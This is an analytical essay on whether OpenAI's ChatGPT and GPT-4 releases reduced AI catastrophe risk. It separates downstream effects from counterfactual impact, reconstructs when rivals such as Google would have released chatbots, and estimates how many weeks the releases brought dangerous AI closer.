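# Did a frontier AI lab's releases reduce AI risk? Telling downstream effects from counterfactual impact

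## The claim that OpenAI's releases made AI safer, and the two questions inside it

People who think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether the companies building it have made one more or less likely. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, posted on 24 May 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI risk debate takes place, the researcher Andrew Critch judged OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, "a net-positive influence for reducing x-risk from AI". X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Critch thought OpenAI had reduced this risk mainly by releasing products that were helpful but visibly fallible, which finally let society discuss AI in concrete terms.

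A great deal followed from those products, including much of the public worry about AI that people like Critch had wanted for years. Assessing Critch's claim requires knowing both what followed from the releases and what would have happened without them. The first is largely a matter of record, but the second is much harder to establish because nobody has seen a world without the releases.

### The releases, and what people were afraid of

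On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. Users can follow up or object to its answers. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a research preview, warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and asked users to report its faults. Some of the staff ran a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

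GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It is a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, and was considerably more capable than its predecessor. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model series behind the original ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom tenth. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers admitted from a waiting list could use it. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, presented the launch as part of an already intensifying contest among technology companies.

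According to OpenAI's two posts, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it. A working version of GPT-4 therefore existed by about September 2022, before ChatGPT was out, so the excitement over ChatGPT cannot have led OpenAI to build GPT-4. A company can build a model without releasing it, so a world without the release may still have the model in it.

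OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also compete at or near that level. Some people who work at AI labs also fear catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary.

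One of the signatories was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who later set out the worry at length in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Engineers grow a modern AI system more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Nobody can fully describe the overall workings of the resulting system. Because this process is so unlike the one that produced human minds, there is no reason to assume that the system will hold human principles, or that it will extend them to an unfamiliar situation as a person would. More capable systems meet more unfamiliar situations, and their makers find them harder to check. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved it well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

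Critch's own fears were somewhat different. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15 to 25 percent. He thought a second scenario was more likely, at around 50 percent. In it, AI systems obey their owners well enough, but humanity still gradually loses control of the world economy until some mixture of pollution, resource depletion and war kills everyone. Overall, he gave humanity about a 20 percent chance of surviving the next fifty years, and less than 10 percent without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI.

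### Critch's reasons

Those numbers help explain why public discussion counts for so much in Critch's case. If survival depends on governments acting together, governments and voters have to believe there is a risk to act on, and a chatbot that anyone can try (and catch in a mistake) may persuade them better than an essay. Critch was worried about the technology even while offering this praise, and had signed an open letter two months earlier calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

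The products were his main reason, but he had several others. OpenAI had behaved as its announcements had led him to expect, though he sympathised with people who had expected it to give more access to its models, or less. He thought its public testimony, especially to Congress, had helped humanity face the risk in a healthy and coordinated way. He liked its charter, which publicly sets out the company's commitments, because it gave staff and the public a standard to hold the company to. He was undecided about OpenAI's plans for superintelligence, but he credited the company with being open enough that he expected to find out within a year or two whether he agreed with them.

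He also thought critics were piling onto OpenAI because its public products and statements made it an easy target, which he called shooting the messenger. He argued that other companies would learn from this to disclose less, and the world would know less about the risk. This claim is about the effects of criticism and does not bear on whether the releases helped, but it rests on the same premise that the world is safer when people can see what the labs have built.

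OpenAI defended its practice in much the same way. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for approaching AGI through a series of releases, because a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI also acknowledged the other side of the later argument in the same document, where it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment and undertook to change its plans significantly if the balance between upsides and downsides shifted.

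Critch had thought more about what would have happened otherwise than his critics sometimes allow. He measured the value of OpenAI's testimony against two alternatives: OpenAI making its testimony or products less accessible to the public, and "OpenAI not existing at all". In the first, OpenAI still builds its models and rivals still know roughly what it can do. In the second, somebody else has to bet on large language models, or nobody does for a while. A person could easily think that OpenAI's openness helped, given that OpenAI existed, and also that the world would have been safer if nobody had founded it. Critch thought OpenAI came out ahead on both comparisons, but he gave no separate argument for the second, which is harder to defend.

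His treatment of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, shows why the choice matters. Critch regarded Microsoft's deployment of AI models as reckless and wanted regulators to stop it from training large models at all. Before he saw that behaviour, he had put the chance of extinction from an out-of-control AI at 10 to 15 percent, five to ten points below his new figure. Yet Microsoft could do what it did, as a commenter pointed out in the replies to *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, because OpenAI had gone into partnership with it. If the public conversation goes on OpenAI's account, then some of Microsoft's conduct presumably does too. (The rise in Critch's estimate is not a measure of harm done. He may simply have learned how careless Microsoft already was.)

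### Downstream effects and counterfactual impact

The same commenter shared an objection that an unnamed person had made in a private chat. That person distinguished "good effects causally downstream of X" from X having "counterfactual positive impact", and illustrated the difference with a story.

Suppose OpenAI had not released GPT-4. Its rivals would have felt less pressure, and AI development as a whole would have gone more slowly. Some other product would eventually have scared the public. That scare would have come later, but because AI would have been progressing more slowly too, it would have come at about the same stage of development, with about as much time left for alignment work. To use invented dates, say that with the release the public becomes scared in 2023 and dangerous AI arrives in 2033, and that without it the dates are 2026 and 2036. The public gets ten years' warning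 either way. The release caused the scare in 2023 but gave the public no extra warning. It also sped up the race, and in this example that took away three years in which researchers who were already worried could have been working.

The two ideas in the objection need exact definitions. A **downstream effect** of a release is something that happened partly because of the release, whether or not it would have happened anyway. The **counterfactual impact** of a release is the difference between how things go with it and how they would have gone without it:

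Impact = V(world with the release) − V(world without the release)

V stands for how well things go. For AI risk, V can be the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe, and a release made AI safer if V is higher in the world with the release than in the world without it. V reflects everything that differs between the two worlds, good or bad. Listing good downstream effects therefore cannot establish a positive impact, because some of them may occur in both worlds and cancel out, while harms that occur in only one world still count.

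An action can have a very large downstream effect and almost no counterfactual impact. Suppose a passer-by sees smoke coming from a house and phones the fire brigade, which arrives in time to save it. The rescue is a downstream effect of the call. But a neighbour had also seen the smoke and was already dialling, so without the passer-by, the fire engine would have left perhaps ten seconds later and the house would still have survived. If the passer-by had first opened the front door to look inside, and the draught had fed the flames, the extra damage would be counterfactual impact, because nobody else was going to open the door. Anyone who counted only the rescue would miss that damage.

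In the anonymous writer's story, the phone call stands for the public scare and the open door stands for the race. The story is a good argument against inferring impact from downstream effects, but a much weaker argument that OpenAI did harm, because it assumes the facts that would settle the matter. It assumes that without GPT-4, AI would have moved more slowly and the scare would have been delayed by a matching amount. The writer says the scare was "plausibly" not a counterfactual impact and the race "definitely" was, but it is not obvious why the race should get the firmer word. Another LessWrong post, *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, applies the same test to the race and reaches the opposite answer, that companies were going to hurry to catch up whenever somebody released an equivalent system. The story also doesn't match Critch's claim, because it removes only GPT-4. ChatGPT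 had already been out for more than three months by then, so people would still have had it to be scared by.

One of Critch's supporters also made a counterfactual case, arguing in the replies that society probably had more time to respond than it would have had if somebody had developed the equivalent of ChatGPT later, when cheap computing power was more plentiful. This contradicts the assumption in the anonymous writer's story that the warning would have been just as long. Another commenter disagreed with Critch and thought people were giving OpenAI credit for news of a bad situation it had helped to create. The two commenters disagree about what would have happened without OpenAI, and we can't tell which of them is right from the definitions alone.

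The same dispute now also concerns Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* complained in November 2026 that the company warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it.

### The quantities that decide the matter

Whether a given release made AI safer depends on several quantities, most of which are lengths of time:

- **The wait for a substitute.** If OpenAI had held its product back, some other company might have released something comparable within weeks, or only after years.
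- **The timing shift in dangerous AI.** Dangerous AI here means AI capable of causing a catastrophe if it is misaligned or if people misuse it, and the shift is how much earlier it arrives because of the release.
- **The change in lead time.** Lead time runs from the public alarm, when the public and governments begin to take AI risk seriously, to the arrival of dangerous AI. If a release brings the alarm forward by *a* years and dangerous AI forward by *d* years, lead time grows by *a* − *d*. The anonymous writer's story is the case in which *a* equals *d*.
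- **The change in race dynamics.** Rivals may speed up, spend more or take less care because of the release, and some of that may matter even if the date of dangerous AI hardly moves.
- **The change in usable preparation time.** This runs from the first AI systems on which researchers can do useful safety work to the arrival of dangerous AI. It need not change by the same amount as lead time, since researchers may have had suitable systems well before the public took any notice.

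To convert any of these into a change in V, we also have to judge what people do with the time they get. The pause letter that Critch signed in March 2023 was an early attempt to act on the new alarm. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, acknowledged in its *Statement* (2026) that it went unheeded.

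## What would have happened without the release

Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT's release in the winter of 2022, so anyone measuring its impact has to construct this **comparison world** from what the companies had built and what their people say they were planning. Some people imagine that OpenAI kept a finished chatbot to itself for a few months, while others imagine that nobody ever founded OpenAI. Their estimates of how long the public would have waited for something similar range from a few months to seven years, mostly because they remove different events from history.

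### Building the comparison world

To construct the counterfactual, we start from a decision that somebody could have made differently on a known date. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI's decision to open the chatbot to the public on 30 November 2022. We keep everything before that date as it was, including the models other labs had already trained and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI already had. Then we change the decision and consider how everyone, including OpenAI, would have responded.

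Two mistakes are easy to make when estimating how other companies would have acted without the release. One is to remove the product and hold everything else fixed, which assumes that Google would never have released its own chatbot. The other is to include events that happened only because of the release, such as how quickly Google then released its chatbot.

Since nobody knows exactly how the companies would have responded, the comparison world is really a set of possible worlds. We have to average V, the measure of how well things go, over all of them, weighting each by its probability:

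V(world without the release) = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Unlikely scenarios can add a good deal to the expected delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 60 percent chance a rival would have launched something comparable after six months, a 30 percent chance after eighteen months, and a 10 percent chance after four years. The most likely wait is six months, but the average is nearly fourteen. So an executive who says his company would "probably" have launched within months may be right, even if the expected delay was more than a year.

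We also have to measure the good and bad effects against the same counterfactual. If nobody else would have built ChatGPT for years, its release gets credit for alerting the public years early, but also blame for any acceleration that came from having it years early. Most of the credit and blame disappears if Google would have launched something similar by the summer.

### Four ways to remove ChatGPT

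One possibility is that OpenAI would have released its chatbot later, perhaps in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The public would then have met a capable chatbot three and a half months later, and in a stronger form. Rivals would not have spent that winter responding to ChatGPT. Compared with this scenario, the impact of the actual release is the effect of introducing the public to capable chatbots a few months earlier and more gradually.

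If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, specialists would still have known roughly what was possible, because developers could already use other GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's programming interface. But the public would have had to wait for another company to release a good chatbot, and the size of ChatGPT's impact depends on how soon that would have happened.

If OpenAI had never built the model, it would still have been selling developers access to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and rivals would still have learned from GPT-3 that making these models bigger makes them much better. The public might have waited about as long for a chatbot as if OpenAI had built one and hidden it. But the technology would have been less advanced than in that case, because OpenAI would have lacked the model and whatever it learned from making it.

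If OpenAI had never existed, neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 would have been built. Microsoft would have invested its money elsewhere, and the people who left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic would have been working on other things for other employers. Comparing the actual world with this one measures the impact of OpenAI's whole history, not just the release of ChatGPT, which came late in it.

Critch praised OpenAI mainly for releasing its products. To test whether that praise is deserved, we need to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had built the chatbot but not released it. Most of the evidence on that question is about Google.

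### How close Google was

By November 2022, people inside Google had been talking to chatbots for well over a year. The researcher Noam Shazeer helped build LaMDA, Google's earliest chatbot based on a large language model, in 2021, then left in frustration because the company was slow to commercialise it (Fortune, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who also left Google and later ran Microsoft's AI division, described LaMDA on a podcast as "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", as reported in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. He said that probably half the people at Google were sceptics who thought it would never be safe or would undermine the search business, while the other half saw it as the future of search. "We were desperate to try and ship it", he recalled.

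DeepMind, then a separate lab under Google's parent company, also had chatbots. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT*, published while ChatGPT was dominating the news, pointed out that Sparrow predated ChatGPT but had not become a product. Thibault Sottiaux, who spent six years at DeepMind before leading engineering on OpenAI's Codex, wrote in August 2026 that DeepMind had built another chatbot, LMChat, a year before ChatGPT came out. He said the company shelved it because it might compete with Google Search, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026).

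Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar claim in a 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, the host of Huge Conversations. He said that DeepMind and the other leading labs had been "playing around" with the same technology, and that nobody had foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be. In Cockatoo's machine transcript of the interview, he also says that "we had sort of fairly equivalent systems at the time", referring only to his own side and not to the other leading labs. He added that people who build such a system are so aware of its flaws that they do not realise how useful others would find it. This suggests that an equivalent system could have stayed in the lab for some time.

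Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a Salesforce conference in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". In the same remarks, reported in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said that the chatbot still had a lot of problems and that people would not have been comfortable with Google releasing it. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* adds that he thought Google had more reputation to lose than OpenAI did.

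Six months later he gave a longer figure on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said Google had conceived the same product, and that somewhere in the multiverse "Google probably shipped that nine months later or something like that". His starting point is unclear. Nine months after ChatGPT's launch would be the end of August 2023, but he had just been talking about the Google engineer who decided that LaMDA was sentient. That story broke in June 2022, and nine months after that is March 2023. Either way he was guessing, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a company plan.

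All of these people have a stake in what they say. Pichai answers to shareholders who want to know how a much smaller company got ahead using the transformer, the type of neural network that Google invented. It helps him to say both that Google nearly had the product and that it held back out of care. Sottiaux works for OpenAI, and Suleyman has his own frustrations to justify. Still, people with quite different interests agree that Google had a working chatbot by 2022, so that much seems safe to believe.

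Pichai, Suleyman and Sottiaux disagree about why Google held back its chatbot, and the reason affects how long Google would have kept withholding it. Pichai points to faults in the product. He said on Cheeky Pint that the version he saw was a lot more toxic, and that Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. Engineers can fix such faults in months. Suleyman and Sottiaux say Google feared for its search business, a concern that engineering would not have removed. If they are right, Google might have withheld the chatbot until some other company forced it to release one.

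### When the rivals arrived

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users on 21 March 2023, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, the model that supposedly had not been fit to release. Reviews were lukewarm, and in an interview that appears in News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, Pichai compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. Anthropic had begun offering its chatbot Claude a week before Bard opened, having kept a previous version unreleased in 2022. The Chinese company Baidu showed its Ernie Bot the same week as Claude, and Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, followed with Pi in May.

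The companies were reacting to ChatGPT, so these dates don't directly show how long the wait would have been without it. Google needed sixteen weeks when it was in a hurry, so it would probably have taken at least that long at its own pace. Pichai's "few months" is therefore at the optimistic end, and nine months after ChatGPT's launch seems more plausible for a company with no rival to chase.

How long a substitute would have taken depends on the company most willing to release one, however, and that was probably not Google. Shazeer had already co-founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022. Meta had put its own chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online the month before. Neither attracted nearly as much attention as ChatGPT, so releasing a chatbot was not enough to provide a substitute. It also had to be good enough, general enough and easy enough to use that it caught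 on, and OpenAI's own staff had not expected ChatGPT to do so.

A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* guessed that Google and others were about six months from releasing their own systems, which fits the evidence reasonably well. If OpenAI had built ChatGPT but never released it, the public would most likely have waited four months to a year for something as striking. The wait could have been much longer if Google had held back to protect its search business and smaller companies had failed to attract many users.

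### The estimate of three to seven years

Another commenter in the same replies estimated a far longer delay. They thought OpenAI had brought ChatGPT-like capabilities forward by 3 to 7 years and had, on balance, done more harm than good. They described the figure as "just my eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates.

The commenter was imagining history without a much earlier decision. OpenAI had bet on scaling, the idea that making a language model far larger and training it on far more text would be enough to make it much more capable. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI had also invested in RLHF, which helped turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. The commenter thought few organisations could have tried either approach at the time, and fewer would have.

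There is decent support for this. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, describes how Dario Amodei, then a research leader there and later a founder of Anthropic, wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for such a technology without a clear account of what it would be good for. Hassabis also said, in the interview with Huge Conversations, that DeepMind had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle language and abstract concepts. A lab waiting for a breakthrough has less reason to spend a fortune on scaling up the existing method.

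But Google was also developing large language models. In January 2020, months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2 had. By April 2022, Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. PaLM came after GPT-3 had shown the benefits of scale, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Meena is better evidence because it shows that a rival was working on large conversational models before GPT-3, although after GPT-2. It makes the lower end of the range look more plausible than the upper end.

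An estimate of 3 to 7 years is compatible with Pichai's few months because the two are for different scenarios. If OpenAI had withheld ChatGPT in November 2022, the industry would still have known what a large language model could do, because OpenAI had been showing it for more than two years. Hao reports that a former OpenAI researcher brought DeepMind a memo arguing for scale, and that GPT-3 then persuaded the lab to put more resources into it. So the "fairly equivalent systems" that Hassabis remembers owed something to OpenAI. They are evidence about what would have followed if OpenAI had withheld ChatGPT, but we can't assume the same systems would have existed if OpenAI had never made its bet. In that case, on the commenter's figures, the public would have got an equivalent of ChatGPT between late 2025 and late 2029.

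The same commenter did not think OpenAI deserved credit for releasing its models, since nearly any company with an impressive and useful technology would sell it. Google's decision not to turn PaLM into a product counted against this argument, but the commenter did not expect it to last. They gave Google a 50 percent chance of releasing a ChatGPT competitor before 2024 and a 90 percent chance before 2025.

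Bard had already been open to users for two months when Critch's post appeared, so the forecast, read literally, had already come true. Perhaps the commenter did not think Bard was good enough to count. The later releases that might meet a stricter standard are the newer Gemini Pro model, which Google put into Bard in December 2023, and Gemini Ultra, the strongest of that family, which it offered in February 2024. The forecast therefore holds up well enough, but it was about a world that already had ChatGPT, so we can't use it to estimate how long Google would have waited if nobody had gone first.

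### Whether somebody else would have made the bet

The long estimate depends on how unusual OpenAI's bet was, and the history of invention gives some reason to doubt that any such step depends on one group. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. These include calculus and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once the necessary earlier inventions exist, the next one is more or less bound to come.

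A list of inventions that were made twice leaves out the cases where nobody else was close, so it can't show how often an invention is made only once. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that such lists also undercount duplicates, because many people abandon their work when they hear that somebody else has finished it, and their efforts leave little trace. The history makes it likely that somebody would eventually have scaled up language models without OpenAI, but that could have been on the same day or thirty years later.

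Google, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all built chatbots within about two years of one another, in 2021 and 2022. This near-simultaneous invention is good evidence that ChatGPT was easy to replace by late 2022. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was easy to replace in 2019 because, unlike Bell and Gray, the labs did not invent independently. They all built on the transformer, which Google had published in 2017. They also all had GPT-3 to learn from and hired one another's staff, and Anthropic's founders had helped to make GPT-3.

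An idea can also exist for a long time before anyone releases it. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection some twenty years before he published it, and he published in 1858 only after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in a letter. Without ChatGPT, LaMDA might also have stayed unreleased for much longer.

### Why "nothing" is the wrong comparison

If a lab had never existed, its researchers would have worked for someone else and its investors would have funded something else, so we have to consider what would have taken its place. The commenter who gave the estimate of 3 to 7 years compared OpenAI with the range of companies that might have led the field instead, and judged it better than perhaps 90 percent of them. The commenter gave OpenAI credit for its charter, its unusual non-profit structure, keeping the technical details of GPT-4 secret, and its promise to stop competing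 with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. But the commenter didn't think these things made up for the lost years.

People now make the same argument about Anthropic. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion objected that "Anthropic accelerated capabilities" is not enough to show that the company did harm, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have been at the frontier without it. The participant asked whether, in that world, labs would work as closely with the British government's AI safety institute, and whether there would be as much research on testing models for dangerous behaviour or as much money for AI safety. The participant did not claim to know, and remained undecided about whether Anthropic had been good for the world. One of Anthropic's early investors has similarly argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money,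 so ordinary venture capital would have paid for the company from the start if the safety-minded investors had not.

Critics reply that this argument treats the race as fixed, when the people making the argument helped to create that race. A long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, makes this point in an openly one-sided case against Anthropic. Several of Anthropic's founders had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI partly because they expected somebody else to do it soon anyway, though no other company was then prepared to train a language model on that scale. They then founded another company that competed at the frontier. The author argues that they shortened the time to dangerous AI in both cases, and that their later safety work could not make up for it.

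This reply is strong against people who say someone else would have done the same but don't name a candidate. It is hard to name one for GPT-3 in 2020. By 2021, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI already had GPT-3 and Microsoft's backing, and Google had LaMDA. A new competitor may well still have sped up progress by adding pressure and attracting money. But its effect also depends on where its founders would have gone otherwise. If they had left the field, progress would probably have been slower. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have had one fewer rival and kept much of the team that built GPT-3.

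## How much earlier a release makes dangerous AI arrive

If OpenAI had built ChatGPT but not released it, the public would most likely have waited four months to a year for something as striking. The release didn't necessarily bring dangerous AI closer by the same amount, because releasing a model doesn't make it any more capable. OpenAI already had GPT-3.5 and a working version of GPT-4, so the release didn't immediately let its researchers build anything they couldn't have built before. It could bring dangerous AI closer only through people's responses. Investors put in more money, engineers changed jobs, and rivals moved staff and chips onto chatbots.

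How much sooner dangerous AI arrives therefore depends on how much these responses sped up research, and for how long. If most of the money and people were already in place, releasing a product a year early can make dangerous AI arrive only a few days sooner.

### Two estimates for ChatGPT

The most careful public attempt to estimate this shift took place in a comment thread. In January 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong. He had helped develop RLHF, the training method based on people's ratings, before leaving OpenAI in 2021, and he was defending that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous AI.

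Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT alone should count as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought this was much too high. He believed ChatGPT caught on because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also suspected Habryka of overcounting. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest must be credited with billions too, and the total soon exceeds all the variation in AI investment there is to explain. He suggested asking how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.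 He still said it was reasonable to consider the release "a really destructive decision".

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by 50 percent from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation, and ChatGPT needed to account for only 8 to 20 percent of that to be responsible for $10 billion.

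Much of the disagreement was about how much total investment to count. Christiano had been picturing a narrower kind of investment, and he was happy to accept an extra $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion, a rise of 2 to 5 percent. He also withdrew part of his complaint about overcounting. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each change it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

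They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring AGI. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring it one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the total effect of the release at one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated it at 8 to 16 weeks.

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought a good deal of the billions ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI, while most AI investment pays for applications. He guessed that each of these dollars did three to five times as much to bring AGI closer as a typical dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also expected the extra money to draw in more, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race. Even a 5 percent chance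 of a two-year shift would add about five weeks to the average.

These are guesses, and Christiano said he hadn't thought about his very much. Both men also had a stake in the answer. Christiano had worked on the method Habryka was blaming, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that the method would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

### The investment guesses against later figures

Habryka's guess for start-ups was very accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts private investment in AI companies at $104 billion in 2023. Adding mergers, minority stakes and public offerings brings the total to $201 billion, but that counts only deals, not what Google or Microsoft spent on their own AI work.

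The big cloud companies' spending on data centres and equipment is the best clue to that internal spending. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70 percent a year since March 2023, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. That growth rate implies roughly $170 billion for 2023, though some of it paid for things other than AI. The lower half of Habryka's range therefore looks about right, and $10 billion would have been 3 to 5 percent of the total. Another participant in the thread guessed that the major companies spent only $50 billion on AI, which would make ChatGPT's share larger.

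An extra billion dollars for a frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic would probably advance the frontier more than a billion spread across the industry, but nobody has measured how much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier labs. By Stanford HAI's figures, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, including the cost of running models for customers. Those sums are small compared with the $582 billion of AI deals that year.

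### What a gain is worth in time

To convert a gain in capability into weeks, let C be the level of AI capability and suppose that the pace of progress depends on the level already reached:

dC/dt = f(C)

The time needed to get from today's level C₀ to the dangerous level C* is then

T = ∫ dC / f(C), taken from C₀ to C*

Now suppose that something lifts capability at a stroke from C₁ to C₁ + Δ. The field skips that stretch and saves

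∫ dC / f(C), taken from C₁ to C₁ + Δ

A release makes dangerous AI arrive earlier by exactly the time the field would have needed to make the same progress by itself. Later progress takes as long as it would have anyway, so every later date moves by the same amount. Similarly, someone who gets a lift for the first mile of a walk arrives earlier by the time that mile would have taken, however steep the rest of the road is.

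If capability doubles every year, a one-off 5 percent gain makes dangerous AI arrive ln(1.05)/ln 2 years earlier, or about 3.7 weeks. The shift is the same whether dangerous AI is two doublings away or twenty.

If capable AI is what makes AI research faster, that speedup does not lengthen the 3.7 weeks. The equation already includes it, because f(C) rises with C, and the later stages pass more quickly with or without the early gain. Many people expect AI to speed up AI research, and Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

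The gain shrinks if progress later speeds up for a reason that follows a fixed schedule, such as falling chip prices. If capability is doubling every six months by the time dangerous AI is close, being 5 percent ahead is worth 1.8 weeks. If progress has slowed by then, the same lead is worth more than 3.7 weeks.

If a release speeds up AI progress, how much earlier dangerous AI arrives depends on how long the speedup lasts. If dangerous AI would otherwise be ten years away and the field moves 2 percent faster the whole time, it arrives after 10/1.02 years, about ten weeks early. If the field moves 2 percent faster for only one year, it arrives about one week early.

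| Rise in the pace of progress | Lasts 15 weeks | Lasts one year | Lasts until dangerous AI, otherwise ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 days | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 5 percent | 5 days | 2.6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 20 percent | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 87 weeks |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released fifteen weeks apart, so the first column fits Christiano's view that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI even without ChatGPT. The 20 percent row is roughly the result of applying Habryka's multiplier to a 5 percent rise in investment. The table assumes progress is proportional to effective investment, which overstates the speedup, since doubling spending rarely doubles results.

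The last column also assumes that the underlying pace stays flat for ten years. If spending is growing quickly, a lasting increase brings dangerous AI forward by much less. Suppose AI investment grows by 70 percent a year, as the cloud companies' capital spending has. Spending then rises 5 percent in about five weeks, so a field that always spends 5 percent more than it otherwise would reaches each level of spending about five weeks early. That can bring dangerous AI forward by at most about five weeks, because even shifting the field's whole history five weeks earlier would bring it forward by only that much.

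By this calculation, a lasting rise of 2 to 5 percent makes dangerous AI arrive at most two to five weeks earlier. Multiplying the rise by four, to reflect Habryka's view of how potent the money was, gives 8 to 18 weeks. Neither man published such a calculation, but these ranges are close to the ones they gave, which suggests that most of the difference between their estimates comes from how potent they think the money was.

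The same arithmetic fits Christiano's estimate of his own effect. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. A 0.3% speedup over three years comes to about three days.

### The argument from compounding

The LessWrong post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that estimates like these miss the main danger. According to the post, making an advance slightly earlier can do great harm even if others would soon have made it, because progress is roughly exponential at first and a small early gain compounds. Its graph shows that when the progress curve is shifted slightly upwards, catastrophe arrives much sooner.

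In the replies, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind pointed out that the nudge in the graph moved the field forward by a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. The researcher thought an effect that large would take a discovery like a way to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power.

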